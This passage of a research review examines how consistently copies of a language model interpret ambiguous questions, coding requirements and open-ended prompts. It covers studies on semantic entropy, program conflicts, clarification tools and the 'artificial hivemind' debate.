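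### Chance splits and lasting differences

When two employees read an order differently, the cause is often something lasting, such as training or temperament, so the manager can expect the difference to recur. Copies with the same weights and the same starting context have no lasting difference between them to cause a split. If the manager clears their contexts and gives the order again, the copy that deleted and the copy that merged each have an 80% chance of deleting.

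So a manager who wanted deletion can't improve the next job by keeping only the copies that deleted this time. Of a thousand copies, about 800 delete. If those 800 start again from the same context, about 160 of them will do something else.

Bigelow and colleagues tested whether repeated continuations behave like independent draws from one probability distribution. They divided the continuations from each point into groups and compared the groups' answers. The differences shrank almost exactly with the square root of the group size, as expected if only chance separates the groups. At 200 continuations, separate runs differed about as much as samples within a single run. The method draws each continuation independently, so this result mainly confirms that nothing else affected the answers. It also covers only short answers from two small models.

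Managers can use the same logic to look for a lasting difference between copies. If one deployed copy deletes in 40 of 50 fresh starts and another in 20, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two probably differ in their standing instructions, files or software, or someone has trained one of them further, in which case they no longer share weights.

A chance split between copies lasts as long as they keep their contexts. The copy that wrote "inaccurate" will have that word, and everything it did as a result, in its context until someone clears it. Replacing that copy with a fresh one, Shulman's remedy for emulated workers, would remove this history but also discard whatever the old copy had learned about the job.

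## Repeated answers to ambiguous questions and rules

Short-answer questions are the simplest test of whether runs of one model agree on a reading. Researchers ask a model the same question ten or more times, each in a fresh context, then group the answers by meaning and measure the spread across groups. A second model usually groups the answers, counting two as the same if each implies the other.

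Sampling a model repeatedly on the same question began as a way to get more right answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many chains of reasoning for each problem and took the most common final answer, which raised accuracy on grade-school math problems by 17.9 percentage points. *Semantic Uncertainty* introduced semantic entropy in 2023. It measures how much the answers differ in meaning, since answers that differ more are more often wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it to detect invented answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Both uses suit questions with one right answer, where disagreement between runs suggests an error. When a question is ambiguous, runs that disagree may each have correctly answered a different reading of it.

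*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models of the time on sequences of whole numbers that fit more than one rule. For example, 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number doubles, but with 7 if the gap grows by one each time. A model continued a sequence in one prompt and explained it in another, and the researchers checked whether both answers followed the same rule. On average they did in 67% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. This was far above chance, and more capable models were more consistent. The models usually gave substantial probability to continuations they did not choose. Because the two prompts asked for different things, these figures don't measure how often repeated runs of one prompt agree.

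### Whether ambiguity scatters the answers

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how ambiguity affects the spread of answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) found that the spread rises slightly with ambiguity. The study used AmbigQA, a collection of ordinary search questions for which annotators had listed the plausible answers. One question is what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, and both "anagram" and "dyslexia" count as correct.

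Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered each question ten times at temperature 1. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, was higher for the ambiguous question in about 54% of random pairs of one ambiguous and one clear question. Chance would give 50%. Counting the distinct answers did no better. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations at the end of an answer ranked the ambiguous question higher 73% of the time. The classifier may partly have learned which topics tend to be ambiguous, but the result suggests that the model has information about ambiguity that is hardly reflected in its answers.

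*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) appears to suggest the opposite. Its researchers built 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, another accepts any of several answers, and the third leaves out a detail needed to answer it. The third kind might ask which language "mainly spoken in that region" has official status in India, without naming the region. Annotators kept these questions only if no reading was clearly more likely than the others.

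The five models tested, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, almost never pointed out that a question was incomplete. Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification or declined to answer 3.5% of the time, and the others did so less than 1% of the time. The prompt discouraged such responses by telling the models to provide only a short answer. Their answers to the incomplete questions also varied less than their wrong answers to complete ones. The researchers concluded that models commit to an arbitrary reading with apparent confidence.

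These findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared ambiguous questions with all clear ones, including those the model got wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* compared them only with questions the model got wrong. Both results would hold if a model's answers vary more on ambiguous questions than on questions it can answer, but less than on questions it can't.

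The scores in *Why Don't You Know?* show that missing details make a model's answers vary more, even when each answer sounds confident. GPT-4.1 answered 511 of the 539 complete questions correctly and gave a definite answer to every incomplete one, which the researchers counted as a failure. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was higher for a failure than for a correct answer in 71.5% of pairs. Because incomplete questions made up 539 of the 567 failures, this implies that GPT-4.1's answers varied more on an incomplete question than on a correctly answered one about 71% of the time. The same calculation gives roughly 70% to 77% for the other four models.

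A large gap remains between 71% and the 54% that Staliūnaitė and colleagues found. Wrong answers to clear questions explain part of it, because they increase the spread of answers to those questions. The kind of ambiguity probably matters too. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, tested two kinds with the same measures. One test paired 1,000 intact questions with versions that had lost information, and the other used AmbigQA. With a small Gemma model from Google, the ordinary spread of answers picked out the version with missing information 73% of the time, but it did no better than chance on AmbigQA. With a larger Gemma model, the figures were 76% and 49%.

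"Who won the race?" obviously leaves out which race, and a model that guesses will guess differently from run to run. Many AmbigQA questions look complete, so a model can give the usual answer every time without any sign that it chose one reading over another. Vashurin and colleagues detected some of this hidden ambiguity by generating several clarified versions of each question and measuring how much the answers differed between versions. This method picked out the ambiguous AmbigQA question 66% of the time and the damaged question 78% of the time.

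If the same holds for orders, copies should disagree more about "clean up those records" than about "clean up the old customer records", which sounds complete. The second order may be more dangerous, because a manager who sees matching answers would have no warning that it has another meaning.

Copies that give different answers may still have read the question the same way. For example, one question in *Why Don't You Know?* asks for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. One copy might name the Royalists and another the Parliamentarians, which raises the entropy even though both understood the question the same way.

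A model's answers can also vary because it doesn't know the right one. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Tomov and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Illusion of Certainty* that measures based on the consistency of answers are guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only if the question leaves no room for variation. On ambiguous questions, the measures did little better than chance at predicting errors. *Why Don't You Know?* found a milder decline. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy's average score for flagging bad answers fell from 0.59 on single-answer questions to 0.44 when incomplete questions were mixed in. A smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using other measures, also found a decline. Varied answers can therefore come from ambiguity, lack of knowledge or a question with many right answers, and the total amount of variation doesn't show which.

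### Many samples or one list

To find out whether copies share a reading, researchers have to match each answer to the reading behind it. Requests for database queries make this easier, because queries based on different readings usually return different records. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* gives the example "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office". Either the managers or the employees could be in New York. A good set of queries would cover both readings, but ordinary sampling tends to produce small variations on one. Each sample is independent, so a reading that has already appeared is no less likely to appear again.

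In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) sampled up to ten queries from Qwen3 4B, a small model, for each of 131 ambiguous requests with two or three valid readings. One query covered 21.2% of the valid readings on average, five covered 24.2%, and ten covered no more than five did. Ten queries never covered every valid reading of a request. Some of the low coverage is due to error, since the model's first query was right for only 56% of the unambiguous requests. But if the model had split evenly among the valid readings, ten queries should have covered noticeably more of them than one.

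The sampling settings may have contributed. Saparina and Lapata followed the developers' recommendations, using a temperature of 0.7 and a cutoff that keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 80%. Suppose the choice between two readings depends on a single token, and the model gives the two options 75% and 25%. The temperature changes this to about 83% and 17%. The first option alone now exceeds 80%, so the cutoff removes the second. The second reading would then never appear, no matter how many copies ran, even though the model originally gave it a probability of 25%.

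Looser sampling recovers more readings, but not all of them. In its main test on the same dataset, *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* drew pools of 200 queries per request from Gemma 2 9B. The pools contained at most 42% of the valid readings on average, and high temperatures produced queries that would not run.

Another approach is to ask for several readings in one response. The model then has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them. Saparina and Lapata tried this on 123 ambiguous questions about short passages. Ten separate samples covered 43.8% of the valid answers, compared with 35.0% for one sample. A single response that reasoned about the possible meanings and listed up to five answers covered 58.5%. This method found every valid answer to 35.8% of the questions, about twice as many as ten samples did.

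On the database requests, however, listing answers in one response covered only 23.8% of the readings, no better than sampling. After Saparina and Lapata trained the small model by rewarding it for covering all the valid readings of ambiguous requests, it covered 82.4% of them.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of 100 carefully checked questions, mostly from AmbigQA, and separately asked once for a list of all plausible answers. Each model's target set included only the valid answers the model could reliably give when the question spelled out the intended meaning, so missing knowledge can't explain the answers it failed to produce. The score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and falls for both missed and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the method found exactly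 the target set.

| Model | Score, 50 samples | Score, one list | Exact set, 50 samples | Exact set, one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 33.1 | 23.4 | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen3 30B | 43.6 | 41.4 | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 55.5 | 59.4 | 24% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.8 | 68.5 | 21% | 35% |

Sampling worked better for the two weaker models, and a single list worked better for the two stronger ones. Weaker models put more invalid answers on their lists. Tang and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model write a clarified question for each answer on its list and then answer that question several times. They kept an answer only if the model reliably gave it again.

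Asking GPT-5.5 once for a list of possible readings was more informative than collecting 50 separate answers. A manager with a capable model would probably learn more about a vague order by asking one copy what it could mean than by counting how many copies interpret it each way. The count is still the better guide to how often the copies will clash, because a copy can list a reading that it would never act on.

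### What the model knows

A question can have several meanings even if a particular model can give only one answer. Tang and colleagues use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", for which the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. If a model has information only about the 2016 film, all its copies will name Johansson. Tang and colleagues define a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it allows, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a given model can supply.

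More capable models could give more of the valid answers to AmbigQA questions, although even the strongest fell well short of giving them all. Greater knowledge can therefore make copies' answers vary more. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that questions with several right answers made every measure of uncertainty less reliable for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, but made a few measures slightly more reliable for two smaller models. The paper suggests a difference in knowledge as a possible reason, since the smaller models may have known just one of the answers and kept repeating it.

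Copies that all agree may therefore have overlooked the same alternative. If a model doesn't know that the company has cheap storage, none of its copies will archive the customer records, and their agreement on deletion is weak evidence of what the order meant. A copy that finds a guide to the storage system in its files can see that the order might allow archiving, while the others still can't.

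Tang and colleagues propose that a model should answer if it can supply one valid answer, ask for clarification if it can supply several, and abstain if it has none. Under this rule, the copy that found the guide would ask the manager what to do, while the others would delete without asking. Their definition also excludes readings that a model recognizes but cannot act on. If a copy thinks of archiving but has no access to the storage system, archiving would not count as one of its readings, even though the copy has good reason to ask.

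### One rulebook, several judges

Many instructions at work are standing rules that someone has to apply to cases the rule-writers did not foresee. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how models apply such rules. Three models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's published rulebook for its own models in cases where values conflicted. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42.

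Fleiss' kappa compares how often judges agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of verdict pairs that match, and *P*ₑ is the share that would match if the judges gave the same mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so the same kappa can correspond to different rates of agreement. A kappa of 0.42 would mean that two judges matched 71% of the time if half of all verdicts were "complies", but about 90% of the time if 90% were. Saparina and Lapata saw this effect when three people checked whether the model's stated interpretations fitted its answers to the passage questions. All three agreed on 81% of the items, but kappa was only 0.30, because they approved nearly everything and would often have matched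 by chance.

The rulebook study also compared different models, so it doesn't show that copies of one model disagree. Each judge might give the same verdict on a case every time, so that its copies would always agree, and still differ from the other two judges. Or each judge's verdicts might vary from run to run. Researchers could find out by having each judge assess every case several times, then comparing the agreement within each judge with the agreement between judges. Two models can each be consistent and still disagree, as the tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B did over the Chinese cat phrase.

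## Programs written from ambiguous requirements

Different readings are easier to detect in code than in written answers, because a computer can run two programs and compare their outputs. Given the request "remove duplicates" and the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program might drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 5. Another might keep the first of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Both readings are sensible, but in the customer database, a copy that followed the first would delete every customer entered twice, while a copy that followed the second would leave one record of each.

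The comparison depends on the inputs. Both programs return the same list when the input has no repeated items, and in general no finite set of tests can prove that two programs always behave the same way. Still, having too few programs is usually a bigger problem than having too few inputs. Valentin and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and looked at the exercises where it made errors. With ten programs per exercise, the programs disagreed on 68% of these exercises with 100 inputs and 74% with 10,000. With 1,000 inputs, the share rose from 40% with two programs to 81% with 50.

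### Conflicts between programs from one model

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, built Orchid, a set of 1,304 programming tasks with four ambiguous versions of each. The versions differ in what causes the ambiguity:

- **Lexical:** a word has two meanings. A "pattern" can be literal text or a search expression in which an asterisk has a special meaning.
- **Syntactic:** the grammar allows two readings. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the last word can refer to the sorted list or the original one.
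- **Semantic:** a whole phrase has two meanings, as "remove duplicates" does.
- **Vagueness:** a detail is missing. One task asks for "the product of the digits" without mentioning that only the odd digits count.

The tasks come from two existing collections, HumanEval and BigCodeBench, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them to add the ambiguity. People then checked each of the 1,312 ambiguous versions of 328 tasks, which took over 246 hours. They did not check the other 3,904 versions individually.

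Each model wrote five programs per version, which makes ten pairs. A pair conflicts if the two programs give different results on at least one of the task's tests. The table gives the percentage of pairs that conflict for the tasks that people had checked.

| Model | HumanEval, clear | HumanEval, ambiguous | BigCodeBench, clear | BigCodeBench, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14.1 | 28.3 | 22.8 | 31.4 |
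| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 26.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7 | 22.1 | 16.9 | 28.1 |
| CodeLlama | 24.0 | 38.6 | 50.1 | 47.6 |

On HumanEval, two programs that GPT-4 wrote from the same requirement therefore agreed about 86% of the time when the requirement was clear and 72% when it was ambiguous. Ambiguity doubled the conflict rate from about 14% to 28%.

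Bugs probably explain much of that half. Yang and colleagues treat crashes and timeouts as failed tests, so two programs that follow the same reading count as conflicting if one crashes. This effect can be large. CodeLlama solved only 6% of the clear tasks on BigCodeBench, and its programs conflicted about half the time whether or not the requirement was ambiguous.

When the researchers pooled the programs from all five models, 36.5% of pairs conflicted on the ambiguous HumanEval tasks, compared with an average of 25.5% within a single model. So copies of one model agreed with each other more than different models did. This comparison was not possible in the rulebook study.

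GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and the newest of the five models, DeepSeek-V3, dates from December 2024, so current models may conflict more or less often.

### One behavior from ten samples

Richter and Papadakis tested the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used three altered versions of 378 MBPP tasks, one with ambiguous wording, one with missing details and one with contradictory instructions. They also used vaguer versions of HumanEval and of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. They measured inconsistency, the probability that two programs for the same task give different outputs on a randomly chosen test input.

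For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the altered descriptions increased inconsistency by a factor of 2.79 on average. But with ten samples per task, the programs still all behaved the same way on 50% to 73% of the altered MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. Richter and Papadakis use the term "semantic collapse" for cases where every sample follows the same reading although several are possible.

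The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of tasks. With ambiguous wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average inconsistency of 15.8%, but 59.8% of its tasks collapsed, which means they had no inconsistency. On the other 40%, two programs must therefore have differed on about 39% of test inputs on average.

Some of the tasks where all ten samples behaved the same would show more than one behavior if more copies ran, because ten samples can easily miss a less likely reading. The next table gives the percentage of ambiguous MBPP tasks that showed only one behavior at each sample size.

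| Model | 5 samples | 10 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5 | 59.8 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.4 | 50.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.7 | 73.0 | 23.8 |

The drop for Qwen3 between ten and 25 samples is too steep for sample size alone to explain. Tasks that still show one behavior after ten samples tend to be more stable, so the share of tasks that collapse should fall more slowly with further samples. If 73% of tasks collapse at ten independent samples, at least 43% should still do so at 25. The other two models' drops between five and ten samples are also too steep. Something else probably changed between the runs, so the table is better evidence that collapse becomes rarer with more samples than of how quickly that happens.

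### Harmless and harmful collapse

Collapse is harmful only when the shared behavior is not what the user wanted. In practice, Richter and Papadakis count a collapse as harmful when none of the samples passes the original task's tests.

One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Every program Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number. A user who saw only these matching programs could not have told whether their shared reading was the intended one.

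Harmful collapse affected 10–11% of the original MBPP tasks (10–16% in another passage of the paper) and 23–55% of the altered versions. Running more copies often did not help. Even with 25 programs per task from Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least one was correct on only 52% of the ambiguous tasks.

Agreement is still some evidence that a program is correct. Valentin and colleagues found that the average error rate across 16 models was 30% on the original MBPP tasks, but 19% on tasks where ten programs showed no disagreement. On HumanEval, the rate fell from 11% to 5%.

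Results from the other two collections suggest what affects how often harmful collapse occurs. The rate was about 3% on the original HumanEval tasks, and vaguer descriptions multiplied it by 1.07 to 3.67. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench descriptions include examples of inputs and correct outputs, which partly make up for vague wording. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), the source of the vaguer versions, reports a task that a model solved from the vague description but not from the full one.

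On LiveCodeBench, harmful collapse affected 18–32% of the original problems, and making the descriptions vaguer did not increase it. These problems are hard, so the copies may often have understood the task but made the same mistake in solving it. The rates of harmful collapse therefore include shared mistakes as well as shared misreadings.

### Reconciling the two studies

Yang and colleagues emphasize that ambiguity makes a model's programs diverge, while Richter and Papadakis emphasize that it often doesn't. Much of the contrast arises because one study reports averages and the other counts individual tasks. GPT-4 can have an average conflict rate of 28.3% even if its programs all agree on half the ambiguous tasks.

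The two measures also treat small differences differently. Two programs that differ on one test in twenty count as a full conflict in Orchid but add only 5% to Richter and Papadakis's inconsistency. Sampling five programs per task is enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but not to establish that any one task has collapsed.

Temperature also affects the results. Richter and Papadakis mostly used 0.8. When they varied it for GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP tasks, harmful collapse fell from 15.1% at 0.2 to 10.3% at 1.0. Valentin and colleagues saw a larger effect with GPT-4o. On the MBPP tasks where it made errors, its programs disagreed 54% of the time at 0.2 and 81% at 1.0. Yang and colleagues give no temperature for their programs, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the studies is due to temperature.

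Both studies infer how a model read the requirements from how its programs behave, so bugs distort the results. In Orchid, a random bug in one program creates a conflict. In the other study, one buggy program among ten makes a task count as not collapsed, even if all ten follow the same reading. Weak tests can miss real differences and so make collapse look more common.

The ambiguity in both studies is also artificial. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write the altered MBPP descriptions that Richter and Papadakis used. One original task is to find the volume of a triangular prism. In the ambiguous version, the prism became a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", and a model wrote a program for the area of a triangle. Five researchers reviewed the descriptions and judged 85% of them natural and 93% to contain the intended flaw. The team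 edited the rest by hand until the reviewers accepted them.

A natural-sounding description can fail to convey what its author wanted. Nearly anyone asked for "the product of the digits" would multiply all of them. If every copy does so, the copies agree on the obvious reading but fail Orchid's tests, because the original task counted only odd digits. Altered MBPP tasks that have lost a detail can create the same problem. The 23–55% harmful rate therefore measures how often all the copies miss the original intention, including cases where a careful person would have missed it too. Neither study gave people the same descriptions to find out how often that happens.

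No model appears in both sets of consistency results, so we can't tell from these studies whether newer models collapse more often. A direct comparison would run old and new models on the same requirements, with the same temperature, tests and number of samples. The requirements would also need to come from real users, with a record of what those users meant.

### Tools that wait for disagreement

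Collapse is a particular problem for tools that use disagreement between sampled programs to decide when to ask the user a question. An early one, *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), samples several programs and runs them on generated inputs. If the outputs differ, it groups the programs by behavior and shows the model one from each group. The model then looks for the source of the difference and writes questions about it. For the request "write a function to sort a list of elements", it asks whether the order should be ascending or descending. If all the outputs match, ClarifyGPT treats the requirement as unambiguous and returns one of the programs.

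In the first test, the tool found that the programs disagreed on 140 of 427 MBPP tasks. Ten people answered its questions after seeing examples of the expected outputs, and the share of all 427 tasks that GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. But the tool generated no questions for the other 287 tasks, so it could not have corrected a misreading that all the programs shared.

Richter and Papadakis simulated this kind of dialogue with GPT-4.1-mini, using a second model that knew the intended behavior to play the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, asking questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%. With the original descriptions, the model had reached 75.8% without questions. On 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks, all the first programs were wrong in the same way, so the tool returned a wrong program without asking a question. The same happened on 32.3% of tasks with missing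 details and 49.7% of those with contradictory instructions.

The tool's questions could also lead to harmful collapse, in which the programs all behave the same way but are wrong. The tool asks only about differences between programs that the model has already written. Suppose two programs both get the main task wrong and differ only in how they handle an empty list. The tool asks the user about empty lists, the answer removes the difference, and the tool stops. By the end of the simulated conversations, the programs behaved the same way on every task, and the rate of harmful collapse on the ambiguous tasks had risen from 23.0% to 48.7%.

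Jia and colleagues built SpecFix, a tool that rewrites the requirement itself. It checks whether the programs disagree and whether they reproduce any examples of correct output that the requirement includes. One of their tasks asks for a program that deletes "repeating" connections from a network, which is ambiguous in the same way as "remove duplicates". All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy of each repeated connection, although the example in the requirement showed that every copy should be deleted. Because the programs agreed, a tool that checked only for disagreement would not have asked for clarification.

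SpecFix detected that the programs failed the example. When this happens, it has the model correct one of the programs, compare the corrected version with the original, and change the requirement to favor the corrected behavior. Here it added the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input." DeepSeek-V3 then wrote correct programs.

In an experiment with GPT-4o on HumanEval, the share of correct programs rose in relative terms by 0.9% when SpecFix aimed only to reduce disagreement, by 4.2% when it aimed only to match the examples, and by 6.8% when it did both. Making copies agree therefore helped little without independent information, such as the examples, about what the user wanted.

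This method needs an example to check against. Nearly all the requirements in Jia and colleagues' tests included one, but an order such as "clean up the old customer records" usually doesn't. The manager could supply one by stating what should happen to each of a few records.

The tool could ask the model directly whether a requirement is ambiguous instead of sampling programs. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models tended to answer yes too often. Claude 3.5 flagged at least 93% of each type of ambiguous requirement, but it flagged clear ones almost as often, so only about half its warnings were right.

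When models can ask questions before writing a program, they tend to ask too few. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 419 tasks, each missing one to three necessary details. A model needed an average of 1.65 questions per task to recover them all, but GPT-5 asked 0.70, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 with extended reasoning off and 0.24 with it on. GPT-5 solved 41.1% of the tasks this way, compared with 52.5% when it had the full requirements.

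Gemini 2.5 Flash asked an average of 2.22 questions per task, more than it needed, but many had nothing to do with the missing details. When two details were missing, it asked about both only 8% of the time, and no other model did better.

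## Sameness in open-ended writing

Researchers can't run two essays and compare their outputs, as they can with programs, so studies of open-ended writing mostly measure how alike the texts are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from chatbot users, such as "Write a metaphor involving time". In the main analysis, 25 models answered each request 50 times at temperature 1. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the 50 responses had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum.

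Different models also wrote similar responses. For most pairs of models, the average similarity between responses to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82. Of all 1,250 responses to each request, the 50 most alike came from about eight different models on average.

If copies of a model write similar things when they are free to write anything, they might also interpret an ambiguous goal the same way. This inference depends on what the similarity score measures and how closely a creative request resembles a goal.

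### What the score measures

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Unrelated texts score close to 0.

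No particular score marks the point at which two texts express the same idea. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of responses to different requests, which typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. A score of 0.8 looks very high beside these pairs because the two texts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air, share no topic or vocabulary. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than 0.2.

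An average similarity also can't be converted into an agreement rate. Suppose, for illustration, that pairs with the same idea score 0.9 and pairs with different ideas score 0.7. If half the pairs agree, the average is 0.8. But the average could also be 0.8 if every pair had the same idea in less similar wording.

### A stricter baseline

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged the study's baseline, main example and proposed remedy. They reused responses from 43 of the original models and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

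The researchers found pairs of responses with different ideas in two ways. First, a language model labeled the main idea of each response. Pairs with different main ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8. Second, an algorithm grouped the embeddings into clusters, and the researchers paired responses from different clusters. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% exceeded 0.8. Much of the original similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same language and style.

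But not all of it does. In the original study, 61.2% of same-model pairs had a similarity score above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The main example was the time metaphor. Jiang and colleagues had described the responses as two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 mostly newer models, and a language model labeled what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of responses. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Rarer choices included a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. The river appeared in 90.2% of the original models' responses, and weaving in 3.3%.

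The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 of the new responses offered several metaphors. Of the 617 that gave only one, 85.1% chose the river, so two of these responses drawn at random would both use it about 72% of the time. Pairs from the same model should match at least that often on average, because pooling models can only add variety. Still, about 150 of a thousand such responses would use another metaphor. Time was also an unusually favorable topic for finding sameness, since each model's responses varied less on it than on any of the eleven other topics tested.

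Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study never asked people to answer the same requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and might choose that metaphor as often as models do. The team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of them, so it did not use them as a baseline.

The original study concluded that developers would need to change how they train models, because the alternative sampling method had not restored variety. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this method had never been shown to increase variety, and that rewording the prompt does increase it. They tried five rewordings on twelve topics. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling images, and in another, they told it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Each rewording increased the variety of the embeddings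 in roughly 80% to 92% of comparisons.

The variety of ideas increased less. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labeling model could classify. The effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change that chance could explain. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar pattern in brainstorming, where prompts made individual ideas more unusual but the models' ideas as a group stayed within a shared range.

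Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't conclude that models are diverse. The newer models they tested had an average within-model similarity of 0.805 across the twelve topics, so the effect that Jiang and colleagues measured was still present.

### Comparison with human writers

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages from a collection in which volunteers had written roughly three answers to each prompt. They then had each of 23 models with downloadable weights answer each prompt 50 times.

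| Source of two answers to one prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, run twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

People and models answered the same prompts, so this comparison doesn't depend on choosing a threshold such as 0.8. It also doesn't depend entirely on embeddings. When the researchers measured how many four-character sequences two answers shared, two runs of one model scored 0.275 and two people scored 0.133. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap.

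In all 13 languages, two answers from the same model were more alike than two people's answers. Answers from two different models were also more alike than two people's, except in Basque, where the people's answers were more alike. The gap between same-model and human similarity tended to be larger in languages that the model translated into well. If that association holds, copies of more capable models may write even more alike.

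Comparing one model with several people is relevant to a company that replaces a varied staff with copies of one model. It doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than a person would, because nobody asked the same person 50 times. Comparing different models with different people is a fairer test of models against people, and the gap there is about half as large.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum. Both human judges and automatic methods found the models' stories more alike than the human ones. The leading models tended to write stories with a generic plot, which were close to individual human stories but varied less as a group. Raising the temperature or telling the models what to avoid did little to make the stories more varied.

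Copies of one model therefore do write more alike than different people do, even though the original study's baseline exaggerated the effect.

### Similar text, different readings

Similar text is weak evidence that two copies read a goal the same way, because a single word can reverse what a plan will do. For example, one copy might write "I will delete inactive customers' records after merging the duplicates," while another writes the same sentence with "will not" instead of "will."

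Embedding models often miss this kind of difference. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested nine of them on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". The models gave the headline and its negation similarity scores of 0.93 to 0.97, but gave the headline and a paraphrase that people had judged nearly equivalent only 0.82 to 0.95. None scored the paraphrase higher than the negation. In a larger test, the paraphrase scored higher in 77% of cases where people had judged it very similar to the original sentence.

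The problem may be worse in long texts, where one word makes up less of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences about grants that differ only in "may be" and "may very well be". Their similarity score was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the weakness to how embedding models learn. These models infer a word's meaning from the words around it, and a statement and its denial tend to appear in similar contexts.

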